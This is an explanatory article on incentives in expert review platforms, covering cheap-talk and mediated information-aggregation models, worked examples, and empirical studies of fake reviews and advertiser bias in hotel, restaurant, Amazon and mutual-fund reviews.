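# Recommendation platforms built on strategic expert reviews: incentives and mechanism design

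## Experts, platform and user: the problem and the basic model

A review platform collects judgements from people who know something about a product and summarises them as advice for people who do not. Economists and computer scientists study the incentives on these platforms because the people who know a product best often have a stake in whether others buy it. They draw on two related branches of game theory: mechanism design, the study of which rules lead self-interested people to reveal what they know, and information design, the study of how much to tell someone who has a decision to make.

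Metacritic, a familiar case, covers films, television, video games and music. Critics watch the film or play the game and publish their reviews. Metacritic's staff then convert each score to a scale from 0 to 100. If a film critic gives no score, the staff assign one based on the general impression of the review. The weighted average of these numbers is the film's "Metascore". Metacritic explains in *Why does the term weighted average matter* that it gives some critics more weight than others, according to their quality and stature. The reader sees a single number and decides whether to pay for the film or game.

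That number helps the reader only as far as the reviews behind it are honest, and a reviewer may want the sale to succeed or fail for reasons that have nothing to do with the reader. An expert is anyone who knows something about the product's quality and reports on it, the user is the person who has to choose, and the platform is the intermediary between them. Theoretical papers usually call them the senders, the receiver and the mediator. The problem is to find rules for the platform under which experts with interests of their own still supply information that the user can rely on.

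### The model in four steps

The central model of such a platform is the information aggregation game, which Arieli, Geffner and Tennenholtz (2023) set out in *Resilient Information Aggregation* with sites such as Reddit and Google in mind. The game starts from a list of possible states. A state is the set of facts that determine which choice is best, such as whether the product is good or bad.

1. Chance draws a state, with probabilities that everybody knows, and every expert learns which state it is.
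2. Each expert sends a report to the platform.
3. The platform applies its rule, which it has announced in advance, to the reports, and recommends one of two actions: buy, or do not buy.
4. The user follows the recommendation or ignores it, and everyone receives a payoff that depends on the state and on what the user did.

A report, true or false, affects payoffs only through the user's choice. The experts can also have different interests. In one of the paper's examples, a car's seller and a technician who tested it both know its quality.

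The platform may randomise, so r(state) denotes the probability that it recommends buying in a given state when all experts report truthfully. A platform with r(good) = 1 and r(bad) = 0 recommends every good product and no bad one. A complete rule must also specify what the platform does when reports conflict. With four experts and two states, there are sixteen possible combinations of reports, but honest experts who all know the state produce only two of them. How the platform responds to the other fourteen determines whether anyone can gain by lying.

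### A product that is good or bad

Suppose a product is good or bad with equal probability. Buying a good one is worth +1 to the user, buying a bad one −3, and not buying 0. If the user believes the product is good with probability p, the expected value of buying is p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3, which is zero at p = 3/4. The user therefore buys only when at least 75% sure the product is good.

Without advice the user is 50% sure, buying would lose 1 on average, and the sensible choice is to stay away. The best expected payoff the user can get while ignoring all advice, the no-information payoff, is thus 0. A user who knew the state would buy the good products and skip the bad ones, which is worth 0.5 on average. Any platform that does this user some good lands between those two figures. For a rule that the user follows, user welfare (the expected payoff, averaged over states) is

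½ · r(good) − 3/2 · r(bad),

so each bad product recommended wipes out the gain from three good ones.

The example adapts one from *Mediated Cheap Talk Design (with proofs)* (Arieli, Geffner and Tennenholtz, 2022), which took it from George Akerlof's classic analysis of the market for "lemons", or bad used cars. In the 2022 version, the only expert is a marketer who always prefers a sale, and the customer never buys. Suppose the marketer speaks to the user directly. Since the marketer wants the sale whether the product is good or bad, they will use only the messages most likely to lead to a purchase. Those messages must all be equally likely to do so. If that likelihood were above zero, the user would have to be at least 75% sure that the product is good after every one of them. But the user's confidence, averaged over the messages, must equal the initial 50%, so the user never buys.

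A platform between the marketer and the user does not help if the marketer is its only source of information. If r(good) were higher than r(bad), a marketer with a bad product would report that it is good. Honest reporting therefore requires r(good) = r(bad) = q. The user's welfare is then −q, which matches the payoff from staying away only if q is zero. The marketer also loses in that case, because even good products go unsold.

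An expert can want something from the user and still be believed. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) compares two versions of a job applicant who knows her own ability and faces a firm with one demanding job and one undemanding job. In the first, she is happier in the job that suits her, so she tells the firm the truth and the firm believes her. In the second, she prefers the demanding job whatever her ability, so the firm learns nothing from what she says. The difference is whether what she wants the firm to believe depends on her actual ability. Similarly, a technician acting alone could advise the user and be believed if the technician wants the user to buy good cars and avoid bad ones.

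### Cheap talk and commitment

*Cheap talk* is advice that is costless to give, unverifiable and nonbinding. Farrell (1987) used a similar definition in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*. Formal study of an expert advising a less informed decision-maker goes back to *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), where the expert, in equilibrium, reveals only the range in which the truth lies.

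*Persuasion with commitment* is a model in which the informed party fixes in advance how it will disclose its information. In the standard example, from Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), a prosecutor chooses what investigation to run and must by law report its full outcome. The judge and prosecutor both initially believe there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty. By choosing the investigation well, the prosecutor can get a rational judge to convict 60% of the time. The marketer in the lemons example is not bound by such a law and so cannot sell anything.

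In the platform model, the experts have the information but can offer only cheap talk, while the platform can commit to a rule but knows only what the experts report. Arieli and his co-authors chose this arrangement partly because they regard commitment by the informed party as a strong assumption, and partly because a shopping site determines what customers learn from the information its suppliers submit. *Information Design, Bayesian Persuasion, and Bayes Correlated Equilibrium* (Bergemann and Morris, 2016) classifies a designer's problem as persuasion if the designer has information of its own, and as communication if it knows no more than the players do. A platform that depends on its reviewers therefore faces a communication problem.

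### Truthful reporting and obedience

A rule works as intended only if the experts and the user both go along with it. *Truthful reporting* requires that no expert gains by misreporting when the others report honestly, so it can hold even if an expert would do just as well by lying. *Obedience* requires that the user does at least as well by following the recommendation as by ignoring it.

Obedience looks like two requirements, since the user must want to buy on hearing "buy" and must want to refrain on hearing "do not buy". With only two actions, both hold exactly when the rule gives the user at least the no-information payoff. To see why, let p(s) be the probability of state s, and let b(s) and n(s) be what the user gets in that state from buying and from not buying. A user who always follows the rule expects

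W = Σ p(s) · [r(s) · b(s) + (1 − r(s)) · n(s)].

A user who never buys expects N = Σ p(s) · n(s), and one who always buys expects B = Σ p(s) · b(s). Subtracting gives

W − N = Σ p(s) · r(s) · [b(s) − n(s)]

W − B = Σ p(s) · (1 − r(s)) · [n(s) − b(s)].

The first difference, W − N, is the user's total gain from buying rather than refraining when the platform recommends buying. It is zero or more exactly when a user who hears "buy" is right to buy. The second, W − B, is the corresponding gain from refraining when the platform recommends "do not buy". Both recommendations are therefore worth following exactly when W is at least the no-information payoff, which is the larger of N and B. Arieli and colleagues reach the same result by contradiction. A user who follows "buy" but overrides "do not buy" always buys, and the no-information payoff is already at least as large as the payoff from always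 buying.

In the running example the condition becomes r(bad) ≤ r(good)/3. Bergemann and Morris derive the equivalent inequality for a depositor deciding whether to leave money in a bank that may be insolvent. If staying with a solvent bank pays a third of what staying with an insolvent one costs, the depositor's problem is the shopper's problem on a different scale. Some rules for the shopper:

| Rule | r(good) | r(bad) | Chance that a recommended product is good | User welfare if followed | Obedience |
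|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every good product, no bad one | 1 | 0 | 100% | 0.5 | holds |
| Half of the good products, no bad one | 0.5 | 0 | 100% | 0.25 | holds |
| Every good product, one bad in five | 1 | 0.2 | 83% | 0.2 | holds |
| Every good product, one bad in three | 1 | 1/3 | 75% | 0 | holds, barely |
| Every good product, one bad in two | 1 | 0.5 | 67% | −0.25 | fails |

Obedience is a weak requirement. The rule in the fourth row satisfies it but leaves the user only as well off as with no platform, so a platform that profits from sales has some room to inflate its recommendations. Obedience also doesn't ensure truthful reporting. The first rule in the table is ideal for the user, but it would fail if the only expert were a marketer. Adding experts helps. A second expert with different interests can make useful rules possible, and with three or more, no single liar can change the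 result of a simple majority vote, though a group might.

The equivalence depends on having only two actions. Suppose the example had a third option, buying with a warranty, which pays 0.8 if the product is good and −1 if it is bad. A platform that recommends the warranty for good products and no purchase for bad ones gives an obedient user an expected payoff of 0.4, above the no-information payoff of 0. But a user who is told to buy with the warranty can infer that the product is good, and will buy it without the warranty for a payoff of 1. The 2022 paper left the case of more than two actions open.

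Even when both conditions hold, honest reports and trusting users are only one possible equilibrium. Farrell and Rabin point out that treating cheap talk as meaningless is always consistent with rational behaviour. The same is true of a platform. If users ignore it, experts have no reason to report carefully, and if the reports are noise, users are right to ignore it. Where interests agree, Farrell and Rabin consider that outcome absurd, because people who share a language start from the ordinary meaning of words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. This argument is persuasive for a conversation between two people but weaker for a score produced by an unfamiliar formula.

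### Why honest rules are enough to study

Real platforms ask for stars, essays or ticked boxes, reviewers exaggerate, and readers learn to discount what they read. By the revelation principle, whatever any platform achieves in equilibrium can also be achieved by a platform on which experts report honestly and users follow its recommendations. To find the best platform, we can therefore search only among platforms of this kind, without examining every review format and every pattern of exaggeration.

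Myerson (2007) gives the proof in a paragraph of his Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*. It starts with any platform and a pattern of behaviour from which nobody wants to depart. A second platform asks every expert for the truth, works out what each would have reported on the first platform, including any lies, and applies the first platform's rule to those reports. It then recommends what the user would have done in response. An expert who could gain by lying to the second platform could have gained by telling a different lie on the first, which contradicts the assumption that nobody wanted to depart. For the same reason, the user cannot gain by disobeying the recommendation. For example, if reviewers on a site always add a star and readers always subtract one, the equivalent honest site collects the true rating, then adds and subtracts the star itself.

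This makes negative results far-reaching. No rule based on honest reports gets good products sold when there is a lone marketer, so no questionnaire or rating scale will either, as long as the reports remain cheap talk and nothing else enters the marketer's payoff. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007), in its scientific background to that year's economics prize, stressed that such honest mechanisms are not meant to describe real institutions. They are easy to analyse, and a researcher who has found the best one can then translate it back into something more realistic. The approach remains standard. Dai and Merotto's *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?* (2026), for example, uses it to study competing firms that share private information through an intermediary.

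### The assumptions behind the model

The model assumes that everyone starts from the same probabilities, and the obedience condition is sensitive to this assumption. A user who initially thinks a product is 50% likely to be good is just willing to follow a rule that recommends every good product and one bad product in three. For a user who starts at 40%, the same rule is worth 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so that user does better to ignore it. A real platform sends one score to many readers with different prior opinions, and following it may be the right choice for only some of them.

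The model also assumes that the platform knows what each expert wants in every state. This is awkward for the setting that motivates the model, because Arieli and colleagues themselves observe that we may not know whether someone who comments on a product hopes we buy it. The assumption matters least when no single expert can sway the result.

The model also assumes that every expert knows the state exactly. In practice, reviewers who have used a phone for a week do not know how well it will work in its second year, and honest reviewers disagree. Without this assumption, a report that differs from the others could be a lie or a mistake.

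Experts report to the platform separately and in confidence, whereas critics on public sites can read one another's reviews. Myerson uses a bargaining example to show how much confidentiality can matter. A mediator collects sealed statements from a buyer and a seller, and sets the terms so that a seller who places no value on the object expects $33.33 whether honest or not. If that seller first learned that the buyer had admitted to a high valuation, the seller would expect $50 from being honest and about $66.67 from lying.

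Experts are assumed to lie whenever lying benefits them. Farrell and Rabin think people lie less than the theory predicts, and also question one another's claims less. Less lying makes a platform's job easier, but the remaining lies do more harm because users are less likely to question them.

Finally, the model assumes that the platform has no interests of its own and follows a rule that everyone knows. Metacritic does not fit this well. According to Rock Paper Shotgun's *Unravelling the magic and alchemy of Metacritic*, the company publishes its conversion tables, in which a B- becomes 67, but keeps the weights of individual publications secret. The article acknowledges that secrecy may protect heavily weighted outlets from fans who would pester them for good reviews. But without the weights, a reader cannot work out how much a given score should change their mind, and obedience depends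 on that calculation. In principle, the parties could do without a trusted platform. Arieli and colleagues cite earlier work in distributed computing showing that people with private, authenticated channels can reproduce what a trusted mediator achieves, provided that they can punish cheats or accept an arbitrarily small chance of error.

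## Why reviewers mislead, and how much it has been measured to matter

The platform model takes the experts' interests as given and assumes that the platform knows them. On real review sites, those interests come from ownership, rivalry, payment, friendship and pride, and the platform mostly has to guess what they are. Some of these interests do more damage than others. The test that Farrell and Rabin applied to the job applicant also works for reviewers. We can check whether what the expert wants the user to believe depends on the product's quality.

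Some sellers review their own products. In February 2004 an error on Amazon's Canadian site revealed the identities of its book reviewers, and a number of the reviews came from the books' own authors and publishers, as Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014) recount in *Promotional Reviews*. Such reviewers have the same motive as the marketer in the lemons example, but they hide it, which makes matters worse. The user in that example knew the marketer wanted a sale and could ignore the sales talk, whereas people reading customer reviews cannot tell which ones to ignore and have to trust all of them a little less, including the honest ones.

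A rival who posts a bad review wants the user to stay away however good the product is. The rival benefits only if the lost customer is likely to come to them instead. Two hotels on the same street compete for the same guest, but someone interested in Napoleon may well buy two biographies of him, so a publisher gains little by posting a bad review of another publisher's biography.

Other reviewers have no stake in the product and sell the review itself. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) describes Amazon sellers who refund a customer's purchase once a five-star review has appeared. This falls outside the platform model, in which a report affects payoffs only through the user's choice, because the reviewer gets the refund whether or not anybody else buys. A majority vote removes a single marketer's reason to lie, but not that of a reviewer who is paid to lie.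 A free product given without requiring a good review is a milder influence because the reviewer keeps it even after a bad review, though gratitude and the hope of further gifts may still push the rating up.

Personal and professional ties also bias reviewers' judgement. *Do Ads Influence Editors?* (Reuter and Zitzewitz, 2005) cites earlier work showing that figure-skating judges favour competitors from their own country and trade votes, and that stock analysts favour companies that do investment banking business with their employers.

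An expert with no stake in the sale can also mislead, if they only want to look well informed. Suppose everybody thinks a product is 90% likely to be good, and a critic's own impression is right 80% of the time. If the critic tries it and is disappointed, the chance that it is good falls to 0.18/0.26, or about 69%. A critic who wants to be proved right will therefore still call it good, and users never learn about the disappointment, which was the only new information the critic had.

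Commissions and advertising are harder to place, because they leave the expert with some of the user's interests.

### A commission on whatever sells

The lone marketer with one product could not sell anything. Suppose the marketer has three products instead, each independently good or bad with equal probability. The user will buy at most one, with the same payoffs as before: +1 for a good product, −3 for a bad one and 0 for none. If the user follows the recommendation, the marketer earns the same commission whichever product the user buys. The marketer therefore has no financial reason to recommend a bad product over a good one, and the slightest concern for the user is enough to make the marketer recommend a good one if there is one.

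When all three products are bad, which happens one time in eight, the marketer names one anyway. The named product is therefore good with probability 7/8, above the 75% the user needs, and following the advice is worth 4 × 7/8 − 3 = 0.5 on average. An adviser with no commission would tell the user to buy nothing when all three are bad, which would raise the average to 0.875. The gap of 0.375 arises because the marketer wants a sale even when the user would be better off not buying. With four products, the gap shrinks to about 0.19. With two, the named product is good exactly 75% of the time, so the user gains nothing from the advice.

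This works because the commissions are equal. If A paid a higher commission than B and C, the marketer would name A regardless, and the user would learn nothing.

Lafky and Wilson (2018), in *Quantity Versus Quality*, tested the same distinction in a laboratory. They also considered that writing a review takes effort, so an unpaid expert may not write one. A payment that slightly distorts reviews could therefore still help users by producing more of them.

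In each round of their experiment there were two urns, each holding two balls numbered from 1 to 100. Half the time the second ball was a copy of the first, so the expert could learn a good deal about an urn from one draw. The expert drew a ball from one urn and could then rate either urn from one to five, at a cost that varied at random up to $2.50. The user could pay five cents to see the rating, then chose between a draw from one of the urns and a sure amount. Every expert also received ten cents for each dollar the user made, so all of them had some reason to help. Each of the 176 participants played 30 rounds in one of four versions, which differed in how the expert could earn an extra $2.

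| What earned the expert $2 | Ratings sent | Dishonest share of ratings sent | Value available to a user who made the best use of the ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | just over a third | 6.9% | 32% |
| The user read the rating, and paid 50 cents more to do so | almost two thirds | 3.9% | 54% |
| The user read the rating and chose either urn | almost two thirds | 10.3% | 49% |
| The user chose the urn the expert had tried | just under half | 25.2% | 21% |

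The dishonesty figures come from the last 15 rounds and count high ratings after a poor draw, low ratings after a good one, and any rating of the urn the expert had not tried. The last column is a share of what users would have gained by seeing the expert's draw themselves, before any reading costs.

The third row shows the results for the commission. It raised the number of ratings enough to outweigh the extra lies, and users did best under it, although their advantage over users with unpaid experts was only marginally significant. Experts paid by their readers were the most honest and passed on the most information, but the fee took so much of the gain that users did better when a third party paid the experts a commission.

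In theory, an expert on commission should have been much less candid than this. In the most informative equilibrium, the expert gives five stars to the urn they tried if they drew above 50, and to the other urn if they drew anything lower. Five stars then means only "this one is probably better". A user should value the praised urn at about 60, because half the time it is an urn that did well, worth about 69 on average to the next person, and half the time it is an untried urn, worth 50.5. The experts should thus have praised the untried urn about half the time, but only 3.5% of the ratings they sent, good or bad, were of the untried urn. This fits Farrell and Rabin's view that people lie less than the theory predicts. It may not carry over to professional affiliate marketers, who have had longer than 30 rounds to learn what pays.

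Users adjusted sensibly to the expert's incentives. When the expert earned money from only one urn, users who saw a rating of four or five picked that urn 98% of the time but valued it at only 52, barely more than an urn they knew nothing about. They believed the expert about which urn was better but largely ignored how high the rating was. After the same rating from an expert on commission, they valued the urn at 58.

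That scepticism limits what a producer can gain by paying experts in secret. Lafky and Wilson estimated this gain by matching ratings from one version with the reactions of users in another. Sales of the favoured product rose by 12% if users believed the experts were unpaid, and by 6% if users believed they were on an ordinary commission. The estimates assume that experts would not change their ratings if they knew users were unaware of the secret payments.

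### When the seller can respond with its price

In the laboratory the seller had no decisions to make, but a real seller can change the price once it knows that customers will consult a reviewer. *Endorsements and Referrals* (Achim, Li and Yang, 2025) models this response with a single seller and a single product, whose value to the user is high or low. The expert knows the value and commits in advance to how she will recommend, so this is persuasion with commitment. The authors justify the commitment as shorthand for a reputation built up over time. The expert earns a fixed amount from each user who consults her, for example through advertising on her page. Consulting her is free for some users and takes time and effort for others. If two policies bring her the same audience, she picks the one the seller prefers, which the authors attribute to small favours such as product samples.

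To illustrate their formulas, suppose the product is worth 100 or 0 to the user with equal probability and costs 20 to make. Without an expert, the seller charges 50, everybody buys, and the seller keeps the whole gain of 30 per user.

Now suppose users can consult an expert, free for a quarter of them and at a cost of 22 for the rest. Honest advice saves a user the price whenever the product is worthless, which is half the time. At a price of 50, the advice is worth 25, so everybody would want it. The seller does better to cut the price to 44, where the advice is worth exactly 22 and the three quarters who face the cost no longer seek it. Everybody buys, the seller makes 24, and each user keeps 6. Users learn nothing, but the option of consulting the expert gets them a lower price.

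Suppose consulting her becomes easier and costs only 10. To deter users from doing so, the seller would have to cut the price to 20, which leaves no profit. It therefore charges 80 and lets the expert tell the truth. Users buy only when the product suits them, and the seller makes 30 on average. Users who pay for the advice gain 10 from it, which only covers its cost. The quarter with free access keep the full 10, so the average gain across all users is 2.5. That is less than they gained before advice became easier to get, even though they are now better informed.

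So far the seller has paid the expert nothing. If it can pay her to adopt a particular policy, which Achim and colleagues call an endorsement, it pays for unconditional praise. Suppose consulting her costs 22 and she earns 4 from each consultation. If she praises everything, the three quarters of her audience who find consulting her costly will leave, so she needs 3 per user in compensation. The seller pays that, raises the price to 50 and makes 27 instead of 24, while users get nothing. The endorsement works without fooling anybody, because it makes her advice not worth seeking. It becomes too expensive when she earns enough from her audience, in this example 8 or more per consultation, so reviewers with few other sources of income should be the most likely to accept.

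A commission per sale, called a referral in the paper, gives the seller less control. The expert can praise everything, so that only users with free access consult her but all of them buy, or she can write informative reviews, which attract everyone but persuade a smaller share to buy. The higher the product's price, the more users want real information, and the more attractive informative reviews become to her. The seller can therefore use a commission to get blanket praise only if the product's price is low and the share of users with free access is larger than the chance that the product is worth having.

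This restriction can help users. Suppose 60% of them have free access, the rest face a cost of 21, and the expert earns 0.5 per consultation. Without a commission, the seller's best price is 100, and the only buyers are users with free access whom the product suits. With a commission of about 6 per sale, the price falls to about 48.5 and everybody buys. The seller's profit rises from 24 to nearly 25, users gain about 1.5 each, and the expert also earns more.

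Those users gain from the price, since the recommendation is still "buy" every time. As in the lemons example, a commission on one product buys praise that contains no information. The adviser's choice becomes informative only when competing products pay similar commissions. Achim and colleagues also predict that referral schemes should be more common for cheap products than in premium markets, which someone could test with affiliate-marketing data.

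### Counting fake reviews

Reviews can be lopsided even when nobody lies. People with very good or very bad experiences are the most likely to post. Even the unpaid experts in Lafky and Wilson's experiment, who had no reason to mislead, were about 7 percentage points more likely to send a rating after a high draw than after a low one. Early buyers tend to be people already inclined to like the product, and ratings may differ between two sites because their customers have different tastes.

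Reading reviews closely is of limited help in spotting fakes. Mayzlin and colleagues discuss a 2011 study in which Ott and co-authors hired people online to write fake hotel reviews and compared them with genuine ones. The genuine reviews were more specific about the hotel's layout, but the hired writers had never been there, whereas a hotel's own employee would know the layout. Any clue in the wording has the same weakness, especially now that software can write fluent reviews at almost no cost. The field studies of fake reviews below use data gathered by 2020, before such tools were cheap and common, and none relies only on the text of a review.

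Mayzlin and colleagues compared hotels' ratings on two travel sites instead of judging individual reviews. In October 2011 they collected reviews of 2,931 hotels in the 25th to 75th largest American cities. Anyone could review a hotel on TripAdvisor. Expedia accepted reviews only from customers who had booked the hotel through the site in the previous six months, so posting a fake review there meant paying for a stay and leaving a credit-card record. The average hotel scored 3.52 stars on TripAdvisor and 3.95 on Expedia, but that gap could come from different clienteles. They therefore tested whether it was wider for hotels that had more to gain from cheating, or whose neighbours did.

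They used hotel ownership to measure the temptation to post fake reviews. A fake review helps one hotel, but getting caught hurts every hotel the owner has, so an owner with a single independent hotel risks much less. When an executive at the Clare Inn in Ireland was exposed for soliciting good reviews, TripAdvisor also removed reviews of other hotels in the same group.

The results fit the expected pattern. The comparisons use each hotel's share of reviews with a given rating on TripAdvisor minus its share on Expedia. For one- and two-star reviews, this difference was 4.7 percentage points higher for hotels next to an independent than for hotels with no neighbour within half a kilometre. It was 2.5 points lower than otherwise if the neighbour's owner had several hotels. For five-star reviews, the difference was 2.4 points higher for independent hotels than for chain hotels, and 3.1 points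 lower for hotels whose owners had several properties than for those with a single-property owner. For a typical hotel with 120 TripAdvisor reviews, these estimates imply about six more fake negative reviews if it is next to a small independent than if it is isolated. They also imply about seven more fake positive reviews for a small independent than for a chain hotel with a large owner.

The evidence that hotels post fake negative reviews of their neighbours is stronger than the evidence that they post fake positive reviews of themselves. TripAdvisor's users might like independent hotels more than Expedia's users do, which would explain the extra five-star reviews. A difference in taste is much less likely to explain why a hotel gets more bad reviews on TripAdvisor when the owner of the hotel next door has no other properties. Adding controls for the hotels' characteristics did little to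 weaken the results about neighbours, but it halved the results about a hotel's own five-star reviews. After further controls for tastes for particular chains, the difference between independents and chains in five-star reviews was no longer statistically significant, though the effect of the owner's size was. The design measures only differences between kinds of hotel, so it would not detect fake reviews if every hotel on TripAdvisor posted ten of them.

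Luca and Zervas (2016), in *Fake It till you make it*, studied the reviews that Yelp's own software had set aside as suspicious. These made up about 16% of restaurant reviews and were more extreme than the rest, in both directions. Restaurants with few reviews, or with recent bad ones, had more suspicious reviews, and chains had fewer. Restaurants facing more competition received more suspicious bad reviews. The 16% is a poor estimate of how much fraud there was, because it includes honest reviews caught by mistake and leaves out successful fakes. The comparisons between restaurants are more reliable, but they could still mislead if the filter treats some kinds of restaurant differently. A second source of data helps with this problem, since the businesses that Yelp caught soliciting fake reviews in a sting operation fitted the same pattern.

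He and colleagues studied how Amazon sellers buy reviews through Facebook groups. Between late March and mid-October 2020, they found about 23 such groups on an average day. Each group averaged about 16,000 members and 568 new requests a day, although the same people and products often appeared in several groups. A seller would ask a member to search for the product, buy it, wait about ten days, and post a detailed five-star review, preferably with photographs. The seller then refunded the price through PayPal. For about 15% of products, the seller also paid cash, averaging $6.24.

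These reviews count as verified because a purchase did take place. Expedia's purchase requirement, which TripAdvisor lacked, would not exclude them, so the method that worked for hotels would miss them. The requirement still makes each fake review cost roughly as much as the product, which is a serious expense for a hotel room but a small one for a phone case.

Research assistants identified about 1,500 products whose sellers were buying reviews in this way, and the researchers tracked them on Amazon. Many already had plenty of reviews, and their average rating was slightly higher than that of comparable products. In the weeks after sellers bought reviews, the number of new reviews roughly doubled and the average rating rose. The rating fell back within two to four weeks, while sales rank stayed higher for more than a month. Sales also fell once the seller stopped buying reviews. Amazon eventually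 deleted about half of these products' reviews, but took more than 100 days on average, so the sellers had already benefited.

A seller who buys reviews may also advertise more or cut the price, so a rise in sales does not by itself show that the reviews caused it. To isolate the effect of the reviews, He and colleagues used a short period in which Amazon deleted reviews in bulk. Products whose sellers had bought reviews just before the deletions were otherwise similar to the rest of the sample, but their ratings did not rise. The products that kept their fake reviews sold significantly more than these did.

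Theorists disagree about whether fake reviews harm users. Mayzlin, in a 2006 model, found that sellers of worse products spend more on fake praise. In a model published the same year, Dellarocas found conditions under which better sellers spend more, and fake reviews then work rather like advertising and can even help users find good products. If Dellarocas's case applied on Amazon, products should have kept their good ratings after sellers stopped buying reviews. Instead, the share of one-star reviews rose well above its level before the campaign, most sharply for young products, and those reviews dwelt on poor quality. The comparison is with the period before the campaign because the one-star share would rise from its level during the campaign simply because the fake five-star reviews had stopped. Ratings are an imperfect guide to how much buyers lost, as the authors acknowledge, but the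 evidence favours harm.

The sample consists of products that sellers promoted in Facebook groups anyone could find by searching, so it does not show what share of all Amazon reviews are fake.

### Advertisers and editors

Professional reviewers often work for publications that depend on advertising. To test whether this affects their judgement, one has to rule out the possibility that a publication's tastes explain both the advertising and the reviews. Reuter and Zitzewitz give the example of a magazine called *Muscle Cars*. If General Motors advertised more than Toyota there and got better reviews, the most likely reason would be that the magazine and its readers like muscle cars.

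Their own study covered mutual funds, whose past returns and fees are on record, so researchers can control for most of what a reviewer might reasonably care about. They compared recommendations made between 1997 and 2002 in three personal finance magazines, *Money*, *Kiplinger's Personal Finance* and *SmartMoney*, with coverage in the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*. On average, 84% of the fund companies that had spent more than $1 million on advertising in *Money* over the previous year had a fund on its annual list of 100 recommendations, compared with 7% of those that had spent nothing there. Much of that gap arises because big advertisers run more funds, but an individual fund from a big advertiser was still more than twice as likely to make the list.

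The authors then controlled for returns, fees, ratings, size, mentions elsewhere and the company's total advertising. They included total advertising because heavy advertisers may simply have better funds. *Consumer Reports*, which takes no advertisements, also recommended funds from companies that advertised heavily. With these controls, another $1 million spent on advertising in *SmartMoney* roughly doubled a fund's chance of a favourable mention there, from about 0.2% to 0.4%. The other two magazines showed similar effects, and the two newspapers showed none. Fund advertising supplied between 15% and 28% of the magazines' advertising revenue and less than 4% of the newspapers'. The comparison with newspapers is slightly imperfect, since the *Journal* column in the study reported news about funds and rarely recommended any.

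A favourable mention brought a fund new money worth 7% to 15% of its assets over the following year. Yet the bias seems to have cost readers little. Reuter and Zitzewitz estimated which funds the magazines would have chosen without it, and those funds went on to earn about the same returns as the ones actually recommended. The recommendations did not predict returns, so there was little useful information for the bias to distort. Readers would have done significantly better with a list of the funds with the lowest fees.

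Advertiser bias is harder to establish when quality is a matter of taste. Reuter had earlier found that *Wine Spectator* scored its advertisers' wines slightly higher than their ratings in *Wine Advocate*, which takes no advertising, would predict. About half of the difference was associated with *Wine Spectator* retasting some advertisers' wines. The other half may simply reflect a difference of opinion between the two publications.

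Car recalls offer a cleaner test, because readers want to know about safety defects and manufacturers would rather they did not. Beattie, Durante and colleagues (2021) compared car makers' advertising in American newspapers with the papers' coverage of recalls between 2000 and 2014. Newspapers gave less coverage to recalls by manufacturers that had advertised with them more regularly over the previous two years, a pattern that readers' tastes cannot easily explain.

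## What experts reveal when they advise the user directly

Without a platform, a user can still ask a shop assistant, read a columnist or consult two people who disagree, and decide how much to believe. A platform is worth having only if its recommendations are better than what the user could learn this way. The lone marketer in the lemons example had nothing useful to offer, but most advisers are more like the magazine editors, who share some of their readers' interests, and such advisers do convey some useful information.

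### One expert with a fixed bias

Crawford and Sobel modelled an adviser of this kind, but their user chooses how much to buy instead of whether to buy. Suppose a product's quality θ is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The right amount for the user is θ, and the user's loss from buying y is (y − θ)². The expert knows θ but would like the user to buy θ + b, where b is the expert's bias, so the expert's loss is (y − θ − b)². With b = 0.1, an expert who knows that 0.5 is right for the user would like them to buy 0.6.

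Exact figures do not survive in this setting. If the user took the expert's figure at face value, the expert would add 0.1 to it. If the user subtracted 0.1 to compensate, the expert would add 0.2, and so on without end. Vague statements can survive. Suppose the expert says only "low" or "high", with the dividing line at c. A user who hears "low" buys c/2, the middle of the low range, and one who hears "high" buys (1 + c)/2. The line holds only if an expert who finds a quality of exactly c is indifferent between the two words, which means that the expert's preferred amount, c + b, lies halfway between the two purchases:

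c + b = ½ · [c/2 + (1 + c)/2], which gives c = ½ − 2b.

With b = 0.1, the cutoff between "low" and "high" is 0.3. The user buys 0.15 after hearing "low" and 0.65 after hearing "high". An expert who finds a quality of 0.3 wants to sell 0.4, which is midway between those amounts, so the expert has no reason to prefer either word.

An expert with a smaller bias can use more words. The same condition applies at every dividing line and makes each interval 4b longer than the one below it, so N intervals fit on the scale only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1.

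| Expert's bias b | Most intervals possible | Dividing lines | Typical error in the amount bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02, 0.09, 0.19, 0.33, 0.51, 0.74 | 0.06 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13, 0.47 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.18 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.29 |

The typical error is the square root of the average squared error. In the last row, the expert says nothing useful, and the user buys 0.5 regardless. A bias of a quarter of the scale is enough to cause this. The intervals widen towards the top, so an expert who wants to oversell is fairly precise about poor products and vague about good ones.

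The vagueness hurts the expert too. The user's purchases are right on average, so the expert's expected loss is the user's plus b², the square of the expert's bias. With a bias of 0.1, that is about 0.041. If the user could trust the expert to tell the exact truth, the expert would lose only 0.01. The expert would therefore prefer to commit to honesty, but cheap talk gives them no way to do so.

Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found incorrect statements in the original proof that such interval patterns exist. They gave a counterexample to those statements and a corrected proof of the theorem, which still holds.

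### Two experts on the same scale

An obvious remedy is to consult a second expert, which Vijay Krishna and John Morgan studied in *A Model of Expertise* (2001). In their model, two experts who know θ speak in turn, the second after hearing the first, and then the user decides.

If both experts want the user to buy too much, consulting both is no better for the user than asking only the less biased one. Suppose both have a bias of 0.1 and the quality is 0.5. If the first expert to speak says 0.6, the second agrees, because neither wants to correct the exaggeration.

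In theory, asking the experts privately and at the same time changes this. If the user acts on the lower of the two reports, an expert gains nothing by exaggerating, because the user will follow the other's honest report, and loses by understating. *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini, 1999) identifies two weaknesses in this scheme. If the experts talk beforehand, they can agree to exaggerate together, and neither would want to back out. The scheme also fails if there is even a tiny chance that an expert has made a mistake.

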